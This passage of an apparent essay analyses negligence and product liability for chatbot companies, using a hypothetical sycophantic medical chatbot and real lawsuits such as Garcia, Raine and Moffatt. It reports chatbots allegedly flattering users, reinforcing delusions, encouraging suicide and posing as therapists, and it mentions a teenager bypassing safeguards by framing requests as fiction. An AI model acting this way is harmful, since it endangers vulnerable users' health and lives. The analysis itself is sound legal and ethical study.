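A better experiment would follow people making a real medical decision over several weeks, and check what they did instead of asking them. A company about to release a less sycophantic version of its chatbot could give it to a randomly chosen half of consenting users first. With the users' permission, researchers could then check whether people in each group kept collecting their prescriptions. This design would avoid giving some patients a more flattering chatbot to see whether they stopped their medicine, which would be indefensible.

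The researchers would ask everyone at the start whether they wanted to stop. They could also give a third group a leaflet with the same facts, and a fourth group a call with a pharmacist, to compare the chatbot with other sources of advice.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 11 per cent of patients using the old version and 10 per cent of those using the new one stopped their medicine within three months, researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would be difficult for a university but manageable for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

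If the same number of people stopped with both versions, the company's choices about flattery would matter less to cases like Nora's than its critics suppose. If fewer people stopped with the new version, and the difference was mainly among those who had wanted to stop, both Nora's wish and the company's training would have contributed to the outcome.

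## What negligence law asks before one party answers for another's choice

If Nora sued the company, she would have to prove that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her stroke, but not that anyone meant her harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a real, pending case of this kind, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

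*A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and injury. Many courts divide causation in two, which makes five things for Nora to prove:

1. Duty: the company owed her reasonable care.
2. Breach: it took less care than that.
3. Factual cause: with proper care, she would not have had the stroke.
4. Proximate cause: the carelessness and the stroke are closely enough connected for the company to be liable.
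5. Damage: she suffered a real injury.

Nora can easily establish the last element, injury, because she had a stroke. A user who read the same replies and stopped the same tablets but stayed well would usually have no claim, even though the company was just as careless towards that user. The other four elements are harder to establish, and American states, where most of the relevant cases arose, differ on some of them.

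### Duty, and the difference between acting and failing to act

The California Supreme Court said in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) that people generally owe a duty of care to everyone their conduct foreseeably endangers. Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* reports that Florida courts ask whether a defendant created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and could control it. A company whose chatbot discusses medicines with millions of people would probably owe them a duty under either test.

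Courts are much less willing to hold one person liable for failing to control another. If a stranger on a train overhears Nora say she is giving up her tablets, he has no legal duty to argue with her or ring her doctor. The main exception is for people in a special relationship, and *Tarasoff* is the best-known example.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, allegedly told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient could create a duty to protect her, even though she was never the therapist's patient. A therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a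 patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The police had no such relationship with Poddar and owed her no such duty. The court allowed her parents to pursue their claim against the therapists but did not decide whether the therapists had been careless.

Psychiatrists objected that their predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only use the ordinary skill of their profession, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings.

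The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot company has a special relationship with its users. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies it had a duty to warn anyone before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Like a therapist, a chatbot company receives confidences, but it has not examined the user or agreed to treat them. The comparison with a therapist is much stronger if Lange is right that developers undertake to act in their users' interests.

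Nora may not need to prove a special relationship, though. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019) concerned a woman who killed herself while staying at the home of her on-and-off partner. Her estate sued him for leaving a gun unsecured and failing to make sure she received psychiatric follow-up. A lower appeal court treated showing her the gun and putting it back in an unsecured place as an act, which needed no special relationship, and the missing follow-up as a failure to act, which did. The Supreme Court later decided the case on causation instead. Under the lower court's reasoning, Nora could complain about the replies the company's system produced without proving a special relationship, but she would need one to complain that the company should have spotted her plan and alerted her doctor.

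### Breach and the Hand formula

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports Gerstner's view that a software vendor clearly owes its customers a duty of care, but that how much care is hard to say. Gerstner's examples of breach include inadequate warnings and errors the developer could have detected. Both could apply to Nora's chatbot, since the company could have tested it for flattery and warned her of the results.

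The most famous attempt to say how much care is enough comes from a shipping case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

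B < P × L

Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about medication each year, and one in a million of them suffers $500,000 in harm. The expected harm is ten injuries, or $5 million, a year. A safeguard costing $2 million would prevent six of those injuries, saving $3 million. Leaving it out is careless because it costs less than it saves. Its cost is compared with $3 million rather than the full $5 million because four people would still be hurt.

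But a safeguard can have costs that don't appear in the company's accounts. Suppose this one looks for people who seem about to give up a necessary medicine, interrupts the conversation and tells them to speak to a pharmacist. It will sometimes interrupt people who have already agreed the change with their doctor. If each false alarm costs the user $2 in wasted time and annoyance, the answer depends on how many there are:

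| False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms | Total cost of safeguard | Harm prevented | Is leaving it out careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.2 million | $2.2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 500,000 | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | Break-even |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | $4 million | $3 million | No |

The answer reverses once the safeguard wrongly interrupts more than 5 per cent of users. At that point it raises about 83,000 false alarms for every injury it prevents. Serious harm is so rare in this example that even an accurate safeguard would mostly interrupt people who were in no danger. The answer would also reverse if the interruptions deterred just over two people a year from getting advice they needed, and each suffered a $500,000 harm as a result.

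Even if one clumsy safeguard would cost too much, a company is still careless if it could have trained the chatbot to state the risks frankly, without interruptions, for less than the cost of the harm this would prevent. The case for a warning was also stronger in *Tarasoff* than these figures suggest. The therapists' patient had allegedly announced a plan to kill an identifiable person, so the chance of harm was far higher than one in a million.

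Hand offered his formula tentatively, to illustrate an idea, and nobody could have calculated exact figures for the barge case. The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. If the company skips the safeguard, it saves $2 million, while ten patients and their families bear the harm. Someone might reasonably think a company should spend more than the formula requires to protect people who never agreed to that exchange.

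The formula also applies to Nora, because the careless party in Hand's case was the barge's owner, who was also claiming for damage to the barge. For an average person who asks about medication, the expected harm is only 50 cents, which hardly justifies a ten-minute call to a pharmacist. But Nora planned to stop taking blood-pressure tablets. If this raised her chance of a stroke by one in a hundred, the expected harm was $5,000 and the call was well worth making, although the chatbot's replies made that harder for her to see.

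### Whether care would have made a difference

Under the usual "but for" test, a defendant's carelessness is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In a civil case, Nora would ordinarily have to show that this was more likely than not the case.

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 patients stopped their tablets after talking to the chatbot, compared with 30 of 100 who read a leaflet. That gave a 40 per cent chance that the chatbot made the difference for any one of the 50, so Nora would lose on those figures alone.

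However, the court should compare the flattering chatbot with a careful one rather than with a leaflet, because the company's alleged fault was offering a chatbot that flattered. Suppose only 20 of 100 patients would have stopped after talking to a careful chatbot, and all 20 would also have stopped after talking to the flattering one. Then the flattery made the difference for 30 of the 50 who stopped, or 60 per cent, and Nora has probably shown factual cause. A trial comparing two versions of a chatbot would therefore be better evidence for her than one comparing a chatbot with a leaflet.

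California courts ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. This test suits harms with several causes, since the chatbot need not be the only cause or the largest. But it would be odd to call the company's carelessness a substantial factor if Nora would have done the same thing without it.

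### Foreseeable harm and later choices

Almost every injury has many factual causes, and proximate cause limits how far back liability can go. In *Cotten*, the Tennessee Supreme Court described proximate cause as "a policy decision made by the judiciary" about where to draw the boundary. Tennessee law has three requirements: the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, no rule or policy excuses the defendant, and a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. The harm must have been a reasonably foreseeable probability, not just a remote possibility.

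*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that language models make this requirement hard to apply, because a developer can't predict which false statement a model will make in reply to a new message. That is true, but courts normally ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, as do Voinea and colleagues. Nobody could have predicted that the barge would drift into that particular propeller, but it was foreseeable that a barge left unattended in a crowded harbour might come to harm. Sayidali reaches the same conclusion about AI developers.

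The company's remaining argument is that Nora's own decision came between its chatbot and her stroke. Lawyers call any later event that contributes to an injury an intervening cause, and call it a superseding cause only if it relieves the earlier party of liability. In Tennessee, a defendant who relies on a superseding cause must prove four things about it:

- Its harmful effects came after the defendant's carelessness.
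- The carelessness did not bring it about.
- It actively produced a result that would not otherwise have followed.
- The defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it.

The company could probably prove the first and third. It would struggle with the second, because the replies encouraged her decision, and with the fourth, because some patients predictably act on medical advice. This test relies heavily on foreseeability, whereas Hart and Honoré's principle depends on whether the later choice was free and informed. So the company could be liable even if Nora's decision was entirely voluntary.

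Courts have been more reluctant to hold one party liable for another's choice when that choice is suicide. They traditionally treated the death as the result of the person's own deliberate act if the person could still choose. The Tennessee Supreme Court applied this rule in a 1965 case in which a man had beaten and burned a woman and repeatedly brought her back when she escaped. It held that he was not liable for her suicide because she had been lucid when she died. The same court said in 2019 that it was difficult to imagine this result today.

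Common exceptions to the rule apply if the defendant foreseeably caused the mental condition that led to the suicide, if the person was in custody, or if the person had a special relationship with the defendant, such as a patient has with a doctor. Tennessee courts now treat these as examples of a broader question, whether the suicide was a reasonably foreseeable result of what the defendant did. In *Cotten*, the court decided it was not. The woman had attempted suicide ten months earlier, but the court found too little evidence that the man should have expected another attempt at the time she died. One judge dissented.

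Georgia is stricter. In the Georgia Supreme Court's *City of Richmond Hill v. Maia*, a police officer had shown his daughter photographs of a 14-year-old girl's self-inflicted injuries. The pictures spread among the girl's classmates, and she killed herself some weeks later. The court held that foreseeability alone could not make the officer liable. Her family would have needed to show that he had caused an uncontrollable impulse or rage, or had a special relationship with her. But a footnote left open whether someone who encourages or counsels a suicide might be liable, as an old Georgia case had suggested. That possible exception matters most for chatbots, because a chatbot might urge a user to act, which the officer never did with the girl.

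California takes the opposite approach if the defendant should have guarded against the suicide itself. In *Green v. Healthcare Services, Inc* (2021), a man killed himself at a residential drug treatment centre after giving staff a note that mentioned being suicidal. The centre wanted the jury to consider whether his suicide was a superseding cause. The trial judge refused, saying this would in effect make the suicide a superseding cause of itself, and the California Court of Appeal agreed.

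Nora has an easier case than any of these families. The traditional rule treats a rational person's suicide as abnormal and therefore unforeseeable, but Nora did not want to have a stroke, and it is normal for a patient to believe reassuring advice. Even a court that follows Georgia's rule on suicide would have no obvious reason to extend it to her.

### A conviction for urging a suicide

The nearest human comparison to a chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves comes from criminal law. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. At 17, she had repeatedly urged her mentally ill 18-year-old boyfriend to kill himself. She reproached him for delaying and dismissed his worries about his family. During his final attempt, he changed his mind and stopped. By her own later account, she told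 him over the phone to go back, and he did.

The trial judge found that her earlier messages, sent over nearly two weeks, were reckless but had not caused his death. The judge regarded him as the cause of his own actions until he broke off the attempt. The judge concluded that she caused his death by telling him to go back after he had tried to save himself. The higher court took this to mean that she had overpowered his will.

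If a court reasoned the same way about Nora, it could find the three weeks of flattery careless without finding that the flattery caused her stroke. Her strongest support would then be any evidence in the transcript that she was about to start taking her tablets again and that a reply about her mother changed her mind. That exchange would matter more than all the earlier praise. Even so, it would be a stretch to say that the chatbot overpowered the will of a competent woman who could have closed the app.

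Nora would have to prove less than the prosecution did. Because Carter faced punishment, the prosecution had to prove recklessness and causation beyond reasonable doubt. In a negligence claim, Nora would need to prove only carelessness, and her account would only have to be more likely true than not. Carter's conduct was also far worse than the company's, because she knew her boyfriend well and knew that he was in immediate danger, whereas nobody at the company knew that Nora existed. But that difference does not show that the company took reasonable care.

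### Dividing the loss

Once a court decides that the company's carelessness caused the stroke, it must then decide how much the company should pay. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the fault. Suppose Nora's loss is $500,000, and the jury assigns 40 per cent to her, 50 per cent to the company and 10 per cent to her clinic.

| Party | Share of fault | Share of the loss |
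|---|---|---|
| Nora | 40% | $200,000, which she bears herself |
| Company | 50% | $250,000 |
| Clinic | 10% | $50,000 |

The company owes $250,000 if each party pays only its own share. Under some rules, Nora could instead collect the full $300,000 from the company, which would then have to recover $50,000 from the clinic. This would protect her if the clinic had no money.

Nora's own share of the fault can matter even more. Tennessee lets injured people recover only if they were less at fault than the defendants, so if the jury put 55 per cent of the fault on her, she would get nothing. In California, which has no such threshold, she would still get 45 per cent of her loss, or $225,000.

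*Acting with AI* notes that general foreseeability helps to show that a duty exists but does not settle how to divide fault between a user and a developer. Jurors have no formula for dividing it and must compare very different kinds of carelessness. In *Green*, the jury assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the treatment centre and 35 per cent to the man who died. The barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking because two other companies were also at fault.

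Tennessee courts would not have reduced the treatment centre's share this way. If suicide was a foreseeable risk of the defendant's carelessness, they do not compare the defendant's fault with the act of suicide. That makes some sense, since it seems odd to require someone to guard against a person's choice and then reduce what they owe because the person made it. Similarly, if the company's fault was training a chatbot that talked people out of their doubts, the jury should not reduce Nora's damages because it talked her out of hers. Reducing them because she never rang her doctor is easier to justify.

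### Other claims Nora could bring

Negligence depends on the company's conduct, while strict product liability depends on the product. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that strict liability applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. If a company tested its chatbot thoroughly but missed a tendency to flatter people about their medicines, it might not be negligent, but it could still be liable for a defective product.

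Nora would have to show a defect in the design or the warnings. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the usual arguments in a recent lawsuit against OpenAI: that the system was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible, and that users received too little warning. The argument about risks and benefits looks much like the Hand formula, so in practice a defect claim and a negligence claim can overlap.

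She would also have to show that a chatbot is a product. Courts generally apply product liability to physical things, and to things that are distributed and used like them, but not to ideas. As Sayidali explains, a book of sonnets is a product, but the sonnets in it are not. Similarly, in *Garcia*, a case about a companion chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). This distinction is harder to make for a chatbot than for a book, because the chatbot's design helps to produce the words. Nora would do better to complain about training that rewarded agreement, and a memory that kept bringing up her mother, than about any one false sentence.

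Product liability can also apply to more companies. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites a 2020 decision that held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery because it was a direct link in the chain that brought the battery to the customer. If one company built Nora's app and another supplied the model, she might have a claim against both. The model's supplier could be liable if the model was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the app and that integration made the app defective.

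Negligent misrepresentation covers false information that someone gives carelessly and another person reasonably relies on. It fits the assurance that Nora could safely stop her tablets, but not the praise for being brave enough to think for herself, which is not a false statement about her health. The company would argue that relying on a chatbot over her doctor was unreasonable, especially if it had warned her not to.

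| Claim | What Nora would have to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care, and this caused her stroke | Proving that a more careful chatbot would have changed her decision |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the chatbot's design or warnings caused her stroke | Separating the design from the words it produced |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company carelessly gave her false information, and she reasonably relied on it | Explaining why she trusted it over her doctor |

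### What moral argument can take from the law

Negligence law shows that a person can be at fault without intending harm, as when a driver texts at the wheel. This answers the common defence that nobody at the chatbot company wanted Nora to stop taking her tablets.

The standard of reasonable care is useful in moral argument too, because applying it means considering what precautions were available, how burdensome they would have been and how much harm they would have prevented. That is more helpful than asking whether the company "caused" the stroke or whether Nora "chose" it, since both can be true. But the legal standard takes little account of a person's limitations. Someone who did their best can be negligent if a reasonable person would have done better, and we may want to blame them less than the law does.

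Legal duties themselves are weaker evidence about morality. In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court described them as conclusions about when people should have to pay, not "discoverable facts of nature." The factors it listed include the moral blame attached to the defendant's conduct, but also how well liability would prevent future harm, how heavy a burden it would impose, and whether insurance is available and affordable. Two companies could behave identically and owe different duties because only one could buy insurance, but it would make no sense to blame that company more.

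Differences between states also show that legal liability is separate from moral blame. A suicide that a defendant should have foreseen might lead to liability in Tennessee but not in Georgia, though the same conduct is equally blameworthy in both states. The company could therefore have wronged Nora even if it owes her nothing under local law. Conversely, a court might make a careful company pay for her stroke because it can spread the cost across millions of subscribers, but that is no reason to blame the company.

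## How courts have handled claims against chatbot companies

If Nora sued, the company would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge would then assume that her allegations were true and decide whether they could support a legal claim. A judge or jury would determine what happened and who was at fault only after both sides had produced evidence.

Courts have decided very few claims that a chatbot led someone to serious harm. A judge who lets such a case continue has not found that the company did anything wrong, and the filing of a lawsuit is even weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

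### An airline's bad advice

The clearest finding against a company came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada did not give the discount for completed trips, and it refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

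Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website that the chatbot had linked to, which is a version of the user view. According to the tribunal, the airline also suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That argument protects the company by treating the system as responsible, which is what List and Wasserziehr worry about.

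The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and it held the airline responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

The decision supports the idea that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But it does not bind other courts, and its facts were much simpler than those of Nora's case. Air Canada had set the rule that its chatbot got wrong, so nobody could dispute the right answer. Moffatt's other source of information was Air Canada itself, whereas Nora's was a doctor who wanted her to keep taking her tablets.

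A company has a stronger defence if it warned users about mistakes and nobody believed the false statement. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the journalist had not believed the accusation and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made errors. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

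Google has so far had less success defending against a defamation claim by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case dismissed, which means only that it must defend itself. Defamation cases also don't involve the hardest part of Nora's case, because the person suing over a false statement did not choose to act on it.

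### Garcia and the duty of care

The fullest ruling about a death is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024.

According to Garcia, Sewell had used the service for ten months, mainly to talk to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and felt he had fallen in love with her. He spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last messages, he asked the character what she would think if he came home immediately, and was told to do so. He died shortly afterwards. The reply did not mention death, so a trial would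 have had to examine whether a well-designed system should have detected what he meant.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as the rules required, and let most of her claims continue. The defendants had argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore no duty to prevent his suicide. Garcia accepted that they never had physical custody of him but argued, without citing any authority, that their control over the app was enough.

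Garcia succeeded instead under Florida's "zone of risk" test. She had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the dangers, and Conway held that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. They therefore had a duty to reduce the risk or take sufficient precautions against it.

This reasoning is close to Voinea and colleagues' argument from control. The reasoning does not require the company to have known about Sewell in particular, and Nora could use it too. But Conway did not decide whether the company had taken too little care, or whether more care would have saved Sewell's life.

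Garcia also alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Conway let a claim for deceptive practices continue on the basis that Sewell had believed the characters were real. This claim depends on the argument from reliance, since a company that invites people to treat a character as a person has little ground to object when they do. She dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct did not meet Florida's standard of outrageousness and was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

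### The line between design and expression

Because product liability does not usually cover ideas, Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms.

She relied partly on a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app was distracting. The court treated the app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

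The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are part of the developer's own expression. He also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check if the US Constitution forbids governments to require one. That last argument became weaker about a month after Conway's order, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, though it is not clear how far the decision extends to chatbots.

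Goldman is right that design is hard to distinguish from speech when most of a system's design consists of shaping its words. It helps to ask whether a court could identify the fault without judging the ideas the chatbot expressed.

| Complaint | Could a court find the fault without judging the ideas? |
|---|---|
| The app has no age check | Yes, because the fault is the same whatever people talk about |
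| The characters say "uhm" and appear to type | Mostly, because these habits make any message seem human |
| Training rewards agreement with users | Partly, because it favours agreement on every subject, but does harm mainly when users are wrong |
| A reply tells Nora that she doesn't need her tablets | No, because the fault lies in the claim itself |

Nora's complaint about training is one of the harder cases. A system trained to agree might encourage her to stop her tablets and encourage another patient to keep taking them, depending on what each wanted to hear. Objecting to that training is therefore different from objecting to an opinion about blood-pressure drugs. The company could reply that it can't make a chatbot less sycophantic without deciding which users are mistaken. That is true, but mistakes about a drug's risks are much easier to identify than mistakes about politics. This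 suggests that the distinction is workable for medical advice, even if it would be hard to apply to other conversations.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that a company could defend its customers' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller do this by challenging a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

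But Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the characters' words were speech. The company had compared them to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she said it had not explained how the two were alike. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas, so the company needed to show that its system's output was expressive too.

Conway found support in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. If a company writes a program to remove posts that support a particular position, the program carries out the company's choice about what to express. Barrett asked whether the same is true if the company tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and lets the system decide which posts qualify. In that case, perhaps no human has chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example,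 but she left the question open.

Goldman thinks her doubt is plainly mistaken, because speech is stringing words together. On this view, the real question is who is speaking. The defendants relied on the rights of listeners, so they did not need to answer it. Goldman points out that this also left them free to deny being the publisher if someone sued them for defamation.

That position is convenient for companies in court, but it is morally uncomfortable because it would let a company claim free speech protection for a chatbot's words while denying that it said them. Löhr's speech act responsibility gap would remain. A company that accepted the words as its own would have a more consistent claim to free speech, but would find it harder to deny that it owed Nora the truth.

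Even if a chatbot's words count as speech, the company might still be liable for them. Doctors can be liable for careless advice, and companies for false advertising. The Massachusetts court that upheld Michelle Carter's conviction rejected her free-speech defence, even though she committed the offence through words. People can also be morally to blame for saying things they had a legal right to say.

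The free-speech argument still reflects a serious concern that companies that fear liability would make their chatbots too cautious to be useful. That concern is a reason to limit liability to careless design and careless false statements, but not to rule it out.

### Google's alleged part, and how the case ended

Garcia's claims against Google raise the problem of many hands. She alleged that Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a system's words. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied computing services for the company's model, and in August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion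 deal under which Google licensed the technology and rehired the founders.

Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway held that Google could still be liable as the supplier of a defective component, or for taking a substantial part in an integration that made the app defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and technology to the app. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough.

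Conway also let a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing continue. To win on this claim, Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Conway thought the employees' warnings made it plausible that Google knew. In 2023, the Supreme Court had held that Twitter did not aid terrorists merely by letting them use its platform like everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character.AI.

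A company's liability for a component depends on what it contributed, but aiding and abetting requires it to help knowingly. This knowledge requirement is closer to Kutz's idea that people answer for a common enterprise because they chose to join it, and it is harder to meet. As Goldman observes, Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with the employees' concerns after 2021, and Conway could not consider evidence of that when she ruled.

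Goldman also fears that any company licensing a language model could become strictly liable for harm caused by products others build with it. Conway's conditions should prevent this in many cases. But the main defect Garcia identified in the model was that it seemed human, which is true of almost every conversational system. A court that accepted this as a defect would need to say how human a model can seem before it becomes defective.

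No jury considered any of these questions. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms. A settlement is not an admission or a finding of fault.

### Raine and the defence of misuse

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that he came to treat ChatGPT as a confidant and that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. Like Garcia's claim about duty, this argument rests on the company's control.

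OpenAI filed its answer that November. It argued that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It said that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk of suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The misuse argument assumes the user view, which is much weaker for a distressed 16-year-old than for an adult like Nora. The argument also depends on how hard the safeguards were to get around. If he needed real technical skill, OpenAI could reasonably say it had not foreseen this, but if he only had to pretend he was writing a story, OpenAI should have expected some teenagers to do the same.

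OpenAI's point about his history concerns causation. If he would probably have died anyway, its conduct did not make the difference. But the same history could count against the company if he told ChatGPT about it, because that would have made the danger easier to recognise.

The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but their value depends on the rest of the conversations. They would help OpenAI a good deal if ChatGPT's other replies were harmless, but much less if ChatGPT was also encouraging him, as his parents allege. Timing matters too, because early referrals would have offered little protection if the dangerous replies came later. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

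Many similar claims are now part of the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which lets a single judge manage the issues they share. The court coordinated the first twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers for the families expected at least 50 cases and that the litigation could last for years.

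One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father recalls that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The repetition resembles the way Nora's chatbot kept returning to her mother. A court would need to read the full conversations, because the word count alone does not establish who introduced the words or what effect they had.

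### Harm to oneself and harm to someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg allegedly killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Their estates are suing OpenAI separately, hers in California state court and his in federal court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. It blames the system's sycophancy and its memory, built up over hundreds of hours of conversation.

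OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, because the state case covered much of the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, for reasons quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He said that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. He also said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks OpenAI knew or should have known about, and that OpenAI might have known users could harm themselves without knowing they could harm others.

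The ruling decided only that the two cases could proceed side by side, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg did not find that ChatGPT caused either death or that OpenAI was at fault.

His point about knowledge matches the philosophical dispute over how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. On the stricter view, OpenAI would be responsible for Adams's death only if it had considered violence against other people. On the looser view, it might be enough that OpenAI expected seriously deluded users to do something dangerous.

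The user view also gives OpenAI a weaker defense in the case of the mother, Adams. OpenAI can argue that her son chose to act, although a severely deluded man's choice would hardly be free and informed. It can't blame Adams for relying on ChatGPT, because she wasn't the one using it.

### What OpenAI knew before two shootings

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, Cross (2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second lawsuit over the shooting.

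In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's case. According to Law360, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. She replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her focus on conduct puts her claim on the design side of the line Conway drew.

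OpenAI's first argument relies on the epistemic condition for responsibility. It would be strong if nothing in the conversations revealed the plan. It would be weaker if the conversations did reveal the plan but no employee read them, because on Lange's account a company is obliged to look for serious dangers it could reasonably detect.

In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, claiming negligence and a defective product. OpenAI had reviewed and banned the user's account months before the shooting, so it can't say that it knew nothing about the user. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026) and decided not to tell the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for alerting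 the police.

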